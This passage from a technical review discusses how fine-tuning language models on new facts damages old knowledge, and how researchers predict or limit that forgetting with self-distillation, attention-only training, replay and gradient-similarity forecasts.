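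It may seem odd that the method works at all, because the teacher does not know the new facts and the penalty pulls the model back towards the teacher's guesses. A short calculation shows how the model can still learn. Take $\lambda = 1$ and the simplest form of the penalty. If the teacher's probabilities for a new question are $p$ and the target is $y$, the loss is smallest when the model's own probabilities are

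$$q = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(e_y + p)$$

The target then has a probability of at least 50%, enough to make it the most probable answer. Kaplan and colleagues used a version that sharpens the probabilities before comparing them. This raises the figure to about 63% when there are only two possible answers and the teacher's probability for the target is close to zero.

This suggests a different explanation of the benefit. Kaplan and colleagues argue that self-distillation protects the representations of similar subjects, and in their measurements it did keep the drift of real places near 5%. But it may also work by limiting how far training raises the probability of each new fact. Standard SFT keeps raising the target's probability until it is close to 100%, and some of each update carries over to other questions. With self-distillation, the two parts of the loss balance at a much lower probability,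 so there is less total change to carry over.

The tests of which tokens matter fit both explanations. Applying the penalty only to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens worked as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary, while applying it to 76 random tokens did not help. The probable tokens would usually include the target country, and the random ones would not. An experimenter could separate the explanations by running standard SFT but dropping each new fact from training once its target reaches about 60% probability. If that protected old facts equally well, the teacher's probabilities for other answers would not be needed.

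### Training only the attention layers

If a developer wants a model to learn a format but no new facts, a simpler option is to train only the attention layers. When Kaplan and colleagues did this, the model answered 94.6% of the known training questions correctly, learned just 1% of the unknown facts and kept its held-out accuracy at 93.1%. When they trained only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, the model learned the new facts and forgot roughly as much as in standard SFT.

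Across all the parts of the network that Kaplan and colleagues tried training, held-out accuracy was generally lower when the model learned more unknown facts. The old facts are therefore probably protected by the failure to learn new ones, not by something special about attention. Kaplan and colleagues write in one appendix that training the whole attention block is not enough to prevent forgetting, but their results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model show that it was.

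These results also fit poorly with the theory of Ghosal and colleagues that unknown facts do harm by teaching the model to pay less attention to the subject. Training the attention layers on 8,000 unknown facts did almost no harm, while training the feed-forward layers with the attention weights frozen caused the full harm. However, attention can still shift when its weights are frozen, because its inputs come from the layers below. This may explain how Dang and colleagues reduced errors by holding the attention layers' outputs in place.

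### A test on ordinary instructions

Trivia questions are a narrow kind of training data, so Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen on 15,000 examples from Alpaca for five epochs. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, picked out the examples that contained facts and wrote a question about each. The researchers held back 1,000 of these questions and measured accuracy on the 229 that Qwen had reliably answered correctly before this fine-tuning.

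Standard SFT ended about 7 points below the highest accuracy in any run, 86.9%, while self-distillation ended 2 points below it and attention-only training 1 point below. Measuring from this peak makes the damage look larger than it was for the model's user, because the base model scored 82.1% before training. Standard SFT lowered that to 79.5%, a difference of about six questions, and self-distillation raised it to 85.2%. The methods rank in the same order as in the earlier results, but the test did not include a version of Alpaca without unknown facts, so it does not show that unknown facts caused the decline.

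Self-distillation did not seem to make the model worse at following instructions. A judge model chose the self-distilled model's replies over Alpaca's reference answers 52.3% of the time, compared with 50.5% for standard SFT, 47.2% for attention-only training and about 40% for the base model. Repeated evaluations of the same base model differed by up to 2 points, so only the gap to the base model is clearly larger than chance.

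### New people in a model trained from scratch

Researchers can only estimate what a pretrained model like Qwen knows. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, avoided this problem by training a small model (44 million parameters) entirely on biographies of 64,000 invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. They tested the model's knowledge about each person with sentence patterns it had not seen for that person, so it could not succeed by repeating a memorised sentence.

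They then fine-tuned the model on between 1,000 and 16,000 new people. Accuracy on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the model had learned much about the new ones, and adding more new people deepened the collapse. Further training alone was not the cause, since fine-tuning on people already in the training data had no such effect. In a model trained often on 8,000 people and rarely on another 120,000, further training on the 120,000 raised accuracy on them from about 50% to nearly 70% without a rapid loss on the 8,000.

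The timing differs from the experiments on pretrained models, where held-out accuracy fell as the model learned the unknown facts. One reason may be that those experiments mixed in an equal number of known facts. When Zucchet and colleagues mixed in biographies of the original people, the final loss was smaller and the model recovered some of what it had lost, but an early decline remained. This kind of replay requires a lot of old data. Even at the lowest setting, about a third of the biographies were of the original people.

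The researchers also examined where in the network the damage occurs. Attention patterns hardly changed during fine-tuning, which largely rules out a failure to attend to the person's name. They then trained a much simpler network, with one hidden layer and no attention, to link 8,192 random vectors to 30 possible answers. Training it on new pairs damaged the old ones in much the same way, which fits the associative-memory account.

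The random vectors had 64 dimensions, so the cosine similarity between two of them was typically about 0.125 in magnitude. Many small overlaps can therefore add up to serious damage even when no new subject closely resembles an old one. The overlaps were probably larger in the language model, because the new people's first, middle and last names came from the same lists as the old ones. These names were more like Bergadena than like an identifier. Zucchet and colleagues did not test any other kind of name.

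They tested the model at several points during its original training on people it had never seen. As soon as it began to learn facts about individuals, it also began to give confident wrong answers about these unseen people, though with less confidence than for people in its training data. It would have scored better by spreading its prediction over all the possible birthplaces. A model can therefore start guessing before fine-tuning, so a test of whether fine-tuning teaches guessing has to measure how much the model guessed beforehand.

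### Whether the lost facts are gone

A fall in accuracy does not show that training erased a fact. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) makes this point about Zucchet's results and others, noting that a different prompt or brief training on a few old examples can restore abilities that seemed lost. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), Zheng, Cai and colleagues found experimentally that such drops often occur because a model becomes less able to apply its knowledge to the old task, even though it still has that knowledge. Freezing the bottom layers reduced the problem.

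A general loss of this kind does not explain why name-like places did much more harm than identifiers, since the task and question were the same for both. But interference could also make a fact inaccessible without erasing it, for instance by altering the key the model uses to look it up. Zucchet and colleagues found that their model still answered some questions about the original people correctly after the collapse, and that its performance on old data sometimes improved later without replay.

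## Predicting which answers will change from the similarity of two examples

Kaplan and colleagues predicted which kinds of invented name would do the most damage, but they did not try to predict which individual answers would go wrong. Two earlier papers did. Jin and Ren (2024), in *What Will My Model Forget?*, trained forecasters on records of past forgetting. The forecasters did much better than chance, but much of their success came from identifying answers that go wrong easily whatever the model learns. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, compared the gradients of two facts before changing one of them. The similarity of the gradients correlated with how well the change spread to related facts, but not with the damage to facts that should have stayed the same.

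### Correcting one mistake at a time

Jin and Ren used BART0 and FLAN-T5, two families of instruction-tuned models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters. They gave each model questions from tasks it had not trained on and collected its mistakes. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model to correct a single mistake, for 30 steps in most runs, and checked its answers to 3,600 examples from 36 earlier training tasks. An example counted as forgotten if the model answered it correctly before the correction and wrongly afterwards. The models forgot between 1% and 10% of the examples.

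In one case, a multiple-choice question about public relations asked which of four items was not a type of evaluation research. FLAN-T5 chose "Media Release", and the researchers trained it to choose "Behavior study", the answer in their data. The model's original answer looks right, since a media release is the only item that isn't research, but the training had a side effect either way. The model had correctly judged two questions about how to lose weight quickly to be duplicates, and after the training it judged them "not duplicates".

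| First word of the answer | Public relations, before | Public relations, after | Weight loss, before | Weight loss, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior | −2.56 | −1.72 | | |
| Media | −2.03 | −2.18 | | |
| not | −6.05 | −9.43 | −2.30 | −2.56 |
| duplicates | −6.24 | −10.02 | −2.23 | −2.63 |

The table shows that the logits of "not" and "duplicates" fell by 3.38 and 3.78 on the public-relations question, which made no difference because neither word was a plausible answer. On the weight-loss question, they fell by only 0.26 and 0.40. But "duplicates", the correct answer, had led by just 0.07 and fell by 0.14 more than "not", so the model's answer changed to "not", even though that wasn't the answer it had just learned.

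### Carrying a logit change from one question to another

To forecast such flips, Jin and Ren start from the one-step formula. A training step on $x_u$ changes the logits of that question and of another question $x_o$ by

$$\Delta z(x_u) \approx -\eta\,\mathcal{K}(x_u, x_u)\,\mathcal{G}, \qquad \Delta z(x_o) \approx -\eta\,\mathcal{K}(x_o, x_u)\,\mathcal{G}$$

Both changes come from the same residual $\mathcal{G}$. Solving the left-hand equation for $-\eta\,\mathcal{G}$ and substituting the result into the right-hand one gives

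$$\Delta z(x_o) \approx \mathcal{K}(x_o, x_u)\,\mathcal{K}(x_u, x_u)^{-1}\,\Delta z(x_u)$$

The residual no longer appears, because the change on the trained question already reflects it. In the earlier worked example, where only a linear last layer changed, the two kernels together reduce to 0.5, so half of each logit change carries over to the other question, whereas in a real network the kernels are full tables of numbers.

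This formula requires the change in the trained question's own logits, which a forecaster can get only by training the model on that question for 30 steps. After that, it saves computation because nobody has to run the updated model on thousands of old examples to see which ones it now gets wrong.

The weight-loss case shows how precise the kernel has to be. About 8% of the change in "not" carried over, and about 11% of the change in "duplicates". If the two shares had been equal, the answer would have flipped only above 17.5%, so a forecast with a single transfer rate of 8% or 11% would have missed the flip. A single rate also makes the large falls on the public-relations question hard to explain. Both words had almost no probability there, so the residual barely pushed on them directly, and most of the fall must have come from kernel entries that link different tokens.

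### Frequency, a learned kernel and a learned classifier

Computing the full kernel would have taken far too much computation, so Jin and Ren compared several cheaper forecasters.

The simplest method counts how often each old example was forgotten in past corrections and predicts that the most frequently forgotten ones will be forgotten again, regardless of the new question.

Another method replaces the kernel with a much smaller learned one. A trainable language model encodes each example as a few vectors, and their inner products determine how much of the logit change carries over from one example to the other. The researchers trained it on past corrections so that its predicted logits would correctly indicate which answers flipped. The transfer rate can vary by position in the answer, but at each position it is the same for every word in the vocabulary. They also tested a version that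 needed no training and used the model's own last-layer representations.

The last forecaster does not predict logits at all. It encodes the two examples as vectors $h_o$ and $h_u$ and learns the probability of forgetting directly:

$$P(\text{forgotten}) = \sigma\big(h_o \cdot h_u + b_o\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and $b_o$ is the log-odds that past corrections broke the old example. The classifier therefore includes the frequency baseline and has to learn only what the new question adds.

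Since at most a tenth of the examples were forgotten, a forecaster that never predicted forgetting would be right at least 90% of the time. The researchers therefore scored forecasters from 0 to 100 using F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predictions of forgetting that were correct) and recall (the share of forgotten examples that the forecaster predicted).

| Model and weights trained | Frequency | Untrained last-layer kernel | Learned kernel | Learned classifier |
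|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART0, output layer only | 63.0 | 69.6 | 73.4 | 79.3 |
| BART0, all weights | 55.8 | 43.3 | 57.2 | 67.2 |
| FLAN-T5 (780M), output layer only | 60.0 | 68.4 | 61.1 | 67.8 |
| FLAN-T5 (780M), LoRA | 43.9 | 19.5 | 36.5 | 48.7 |
| FLAN-T5 (780M), all weights | 48.4 | 12.7 | 40.9 | 51.5 |
| FLAN-T5 (3B), output layer only | 63.6 | 59.0 | 55.1 | 65.9 |
| FLAN-T5 (3B), LoRA | 41.4 | 17.5 | 31.4 | 43.0 |

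Only the untrained kernel takes its similarities from the starting weights. It works fairly well when training changes only the output layer, because the last-layer representations then give the true kernel. When other layers can also change, it does worse than counting past losses, and on FLAN-T5 it is nearly useless. Last-layer similarity fails here, but the full kernel might have done better.

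The learned kernel beat the frequency baseline on BART0, though only by 1.4 points when all the weights were trained. On FLAN-T5 it fell below the baseline except when only the smaller model's output layer was trained. Jin and Ren suspect that the learned version oversimplifies the kernel for this model, which fits the weight-loss case. The classifier beat the baseline in every setting, but it learned its similarities from thousands of recorded outcomes. This shows that patterns in past forgetting can be learned, which is a weaker result than showing that they can be found in the starting weights.

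### How much general fragility explains

On FLAN-T5 with LoRA or full fine-tuning, the classifier scored only 1.6 to 4.7 F1 points higher than the frequency baseline. On BART0 with full fine-tuning, the gap was 11.4 points. For FLAN-T5, whether an old answer changes clearly depends more on the old example than on the new one the model learns, though F1 scores don't measure exactly how much each contributes.

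The classifier may also rely on fragility more than these gaps suggest. The researchers tested it on new corrections but on the same 3,600 old examples as in training, so it could learn which of them break easily even without the frequency term. Removing that term lowered the score by at most 2 points in the main tests, but by far more when the corrections came from unfamiliar tasks. On those tasks, the full BART0 classifier scored about 50, and the classifier without the frequency term scored only 34.9. Learned similarity alone therefore did worse than the frequency baseline, which ignores the new question and scored 46.2.

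Small margins probably explain some of this fragility. "Duplicates" led by so little on the weight-loss question that many different corrections could have changed the answer. A forecaster based only on starting margins would be another useful baseline, and it wouldn't require a record of past forgetting.

In later work, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, measured fragility on a much larger scale. They fine-tuned OLMo models on 85 tasks, one at a time, and recorded how much each run raised the loss on about 142,000 documents from the pre-training data. If $z_{ij}$ is the rise in loss on document $j$ after learning task $i$, the simplest pattern is

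$$z_{ij} \approx \alpha_i\,\beta_j$$

where $\alpha_i$ is how much damage the task does overall and $\beta_j$ is how easily the document suffers. Under this pattern, every task damages the same documents most. It accounted for more than half of the variation, and adding two more products of the same form raised the figure to at least 69%. On a smaller set of 19 tasks, three such products explained over 88% of the variation in the older Pythia and MPT models but only about 65% in the newer OLMo2. What a model forgets may therefore depend more on what it learns in newer models.

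These patterns make it possible to predict forgetting without looking at the content of the examples, much as a film service recommends films from other viewers' ratings. After fine-tuning on a new task, the researchers measured forgetting on 30 old examples and used earlier runs to predict it on the rest. For OLMo-7B-Instruct, this method had an F1 score of 58.2, compared with 55.5 for a version of their earlier similarity classifier and 55.8 for a simple sum of a task effect and an example effect. On unfamiliar kinds of tasks, all the methods scored between 42.9 and 44.1. Predicting forgetting this way also requires some fine-tuning first.

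*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* offers a reason why pairwise similarity might add so little. Its authors study a small associative memory in which all the keys share a common part:

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

Because the direction $\mu$ is the same for every fact and $e_i$ is random, any old fact and any new one overlap by about $\alpha$. Overlap between subjects therefore cannot show which old facts are at risk. In this model, which facts are lost first depends on the answers. When all the new answers came from one half of the vocabulary, training pushed every old fact towards that half. The model soon lost old facts whose answers lay in the other half but kept most of the rest. When the new answers came from both halves, the pushes largely cancelled and forgetting was gradual. This supports the idea that an even spread of countries protected real places in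 Kaplan's runs with random identifiers.

The model then partly recovered the lost facts, although it never trained on them again. Once it had learned the new facts individually, the shared push interfered with the new answers too, and training reversed it. The same sequence occurred in a transformer trained on invented biographies. A forecast from the starting weights might correctly predict the early collapse but be wrong about which facts the model has lost at the end.

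### Replaying the examples at risk

Replay mixes old examples into the new training to prevent forgetting, and even a rough forecast can help a developer choose which ones. Jin and Ren corrected a series of mistakes one after another, replaying a small batch of old examples every few steps and training the model to keep its original outputs on them. The table gives the percentage fall in the number of old examples the model answered correctly.

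| Examples replayed | BART0, all weights | FLAN-T5 (780M), LoRA | FLAN-T5 (780M), all weights | FLAN-T5 (3B), LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 | 5.5 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| Random | 5.8 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Often forgotten in the past | 4.6 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Forecast by the learned kernel | 1.8 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Forecast by the learned classifier | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Actually forgotten | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.03 |

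Replaying the examples that the classifier predicted the model would forget worked almost as well as replaying those it actually forgets, despite F1 scores as low as 43. Mistakes in the forecast probably matter little because replaying an example that was never at risk does little harm. The classifier was clearly better than the frequency baseline with LoRA, but only slightly better with full fine-tuning of FLAN-T5.

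In the later study by Jin and Ren, replaying documents chosen by the inner product of their gradients with those of the new task worked no better on OLMo-1B than replaying random ones. Choosing documents by the forecasts from past forgetting reduced the loss on pre-training data by a statistically significant amount, but did not significantly improve results on standard benchmarks.

### Gradient similarity and edited facts

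Qin and colleagues tested gradient similarity as a predictor without training it on past outcomes. They studied knowledge editing, which changes one fact in a model by altering selected weights. The two editing methods they used, ROME and MEMIT, calculate a change to the feed-forward layers that seem to store the fact. This procedure differs from SFT, but the question of which other answers will change is the same.

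In their running example, an edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria. A consistent model should then also say that DiCaprio speaks Arabic. Existing methods make the direct change more than 90% of the time but struggle to carry even half of the related facts along with it. For a fact $x$ with question $q_x$ and answer $a_x$, and a related fact $y$, Qin and colleagues measure

$$\text{GradSim}(x, y) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta P(a_x \mid q_x),\ \nabla_\theta P(a_y \mid q_y)\big)$$

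before the edit. This is closely related to the kernel. The inner product of two answers' log-probability gradients is, to first order, the effect that an SFT step on one answer has on the log-probability of the other, per unit of step size. The cosine keeps the direction of that effect and drops its size, so it contains neither the residual nor the margin.

The researchers compared GradSim with how much an edit raised the probability of the correct new answer to a related question, using GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B. The correlation reached 0.85. This is a strong result for a measurement made on the unedited model, but the points in their plots fall into two clusters, which the researchers think are successful and unsuccessful edits. Two clusters can produce a high correlation even if similarity predicts little within either of them.

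#### The "Syria" errors

After the edit, a model may also answer "Syria" when asked what language DiCaprio speaks. Qin and colleagues call this reuse of the answer an over-ripple error.

Qin and colleagues compared two possible answers to the same question. The gradient for the edited fact was much more similar to the gradient for answering "Syria" to the language question than to that for answering "Arabic". A method that considered only the two questions would miss this difference, because both answers follow the same question. The kernel has separate entries for separate answers, so it can in principle predict which wrong answer will become more likely. But they reported how similarity was distributed over many cases and did not test whether it could predict the error in a single case.

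Negation causes a related problem. The edited models again continued "Leonardo is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients of the original and negated statements were very similar, and their probabilities rose almost together. The abstract nevertheless links failures of this kind to very low similarity. The detailed results make more sense under the one-step formula, which implies that the probabilities of strongly coupled answers change together whether or not logic requires it. Low similarity did accompany failure across languages. When the researchers edited a fact in one of a bilingual model's languages and asked about it in the other, similarity was close to zero and the change rarely carried over.

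High gradient similarity is therefore a sign that a change will spread, and someone still has to judge whether it ought to.

### Facts that should stay the same

For hallucination, it is more important to predict changes to facts that an edit should leave alone. Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between GradSim and the change in probability for such facts. They take this to confirm that GradSim is specific to facts that ought to change. A less favourable reading is that GradSim failed to predict unwanted damage. Gradient descent does not distinguish between facts the user wants to keep and facts that ought to change, so a measure of how training on one fact affects another should apply to both kinds.

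Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, found a similar split. They applied five editing methods to GPT-J and checked facts related to each edit. On average, the models updated 62.5% of the facts that should have changed and went wrong on 64.7% of those that should not. They then divided the edits into thirds by several measurements of the unedited model and compared the outcomes.

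Gradient cosine rose with wanted changes for most methods, but its link with unwanted damage was weaker. A better sign of damage was the overlap between the keys of the edited fact and of the facts to be kept. This agrees with the associative-memory account. The clearest sign was how tightly the keys of the preserved facts clustered together:

$$\lambda = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \lVert k_j - \bar{k}\rVert^2\right)^{-1}$$

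where $\bar{k}$ is the average of the $N$ keys. This number does not depend on the edited fact at all. Like the frequency with which an example is forgotten, it measures how vulnerable the old facts are in general. Huang and colleagues caution that all these patterns are correlations in naturally occurring neighbourhoods.

An edit can also disturb facts in an unrelated field. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, compared two predictors of these changes on 1,000 pairs of an edited fact and another fact. They tested five editing methods on each of three models. GradSim had a rank correlation of 0.31 to 0.69 with the size of the change. The cosine between the two facts' hidden states at a single middle layer had a rank correlation of 0.70 to 0.92. A gradient for the largest model takes up about 32 gigabytes, compared with about 16 kilobytes for the hidden state.

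Baser's group and Qin's group measured different things, which may explain why Qin's data show no correlation. Baser's group ignored the direction of the change, while Qin's group tracked whether the answer became more or less probable. Similarity could predict how much an answer changes without predicting the direction. Baser's group also chose pairs that covered a wide range of effects, which tends to raise a correlation above its value for randomly chosen pairs. For Llama 3, their analysis of individual layers gives correlations of only 0.62 to 0.71 for hidden states, compared with 0.80 to 0.88 in their main results for what appears to be the same measurement.

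The hidden state may have an advantage specific to editing. The editing methods tested change only a few feed-forward layers, and a hidden state from that part of the network reflects what those layers receive. A gradient over the whole model also includes weights that the edit leaves alone. When SFT changes every layer, one layer's hidden state would miss part of the coupling, as it did in the FLAN-T5 tests.

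Such a forecast could also help repair damage. In *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024) look for damage among facts whose embeddings are similar to that of the edited fact, then retrain the model on the facts that changed most. They report that this cut the strength of the side effects by about 55%. But in many of their comparisons, facts close to the edit in a knowledge graph, a database of linked entities, changed more than facts with similar embeddings.

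### Raw gradients as a forecast for fine-tuning

Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, tested gradient similarity directly in SFT. They sorted the questions in four multiple-choice benchmarks into those a model answered correctly and those it got wrong, and then trained it on the second group. For each question $m$ in the first group, they took the inner product of its loss gradient with the average loss gradient of the training set:

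$$S_m = \nabla_\theta L_m \cdot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}, \qquad \Delta L_m \approx -\eta\,S_m$$

A negative value means that a small training step raises the loss on the old question. Among the questions with negative values, the researchers compared the most negative third with the third closest to zero.

Qwen2.5-1.5B forgot 48.9% of the MMLU questions in the most negative third and 1.4% of those in the third closest to zero. Models forgot more of the most negative third in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, usually by a wide margin. The exception to the wide margin was LLaMA 3.2 3B on medical questions, where the figures were 12.6% and 11.1%.

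This is the most favourable result for gradient similarity in SFT, but part of it may again reflect fragility. The size of an inner product grows with the length of the gradients, and a question's loss gradient is longer, other things being equal, when the model is less sure of the answer. Questions with small margins would therefore tend to fall in the extreme groups, and their answers are also the easiest to lose. Repeating the comparison with cosines, or among questions with equal margins, would show how much the direction of the gradients matters. Yang and colleagues also measured similarity to the whole training set, so their result concerns which old answers are at risk and doesn't identify the training example responsible.

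The later study by Jin and Ren found almost the opposite. Across its tasks and documents, the correlation between forgetting and the inner product of gradients was only 0.06. Overlap in wording and similarity of internal representations predicted forgetting no better. Yang's group compared extreme groups of questions in the same format and from the same benchmark, whereas Jin and Ren computed their correlations over long documents on every subject and tasks that were often unrelated to them.

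Jin and Ren also tried replacing the task's gradient with the actual change in the weights after fine-tuning. This removes any error in estimating how training would change the weights, yet the correlation was −0.003. The straight-line approximation may have failed over the 1,000 training steps. Jin and Ren also compressed the gradients with a random projection to save storage, which adds noise that could hide a weak relation.

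Similarity of meaning can't replace similarity of gradients either. *GradientSpace* (2025) compared 500 pairs of sentences in Llama 2 7B and reports that the similarity of their embeddings was a poor guide to the similarity of their LoRA gradients. For whole tasks, however, the kernel at the start of training can be informative. Wang and colleagues used it to predict answers in finance, law and psychology without fine-tuning the model, and reached about 90% of the accuracy of fine-tuning.

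Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tested the limits of forecasts for individual facts. They chose 64 facts to protect in models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, then trained the models on new facts with LoRA, usually for 40 steps. During a trial run, they made small changes to the weights in eight directions, replayed the rest of the training and recorded how each protected fact's margin changed. These measurements predicted the effects of other small changes to the weights with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998.

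Five preregistered forecasts of forgetting, based on the same measurements, failed. In the smallest model, losing a fact required a change in the weights about 18 times larger than any on which the predictions had been tested. The kernel's stability over a run also matters, because a fact's sensitivity to small changes in the weights can change during training.

They had more success identifying safe facts. Let $a$ be roughly the smallest margin a fact had during the trial run, and let $R$ be a limit on how far changes in its sensitivity could shift that margin. Among facts that survived the trial run, those with $R < a$ were never forgotten in 44,976 checks over repeated runs with the training data in a different order. These made up 31% of the surviving facts. Most of the others also survived the repeated runs, so a large $R$ does not mean that a fact will be lost.

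The median measurement took about as much compute as 38 ordinary training runs of 40 steps, and the measurements require the trial run as well as the starting weights. Su and Zhang used plain stochastic gradient descent. With Adam, the margins stopped changing in proportion to the size of a nudge after about ten steps.
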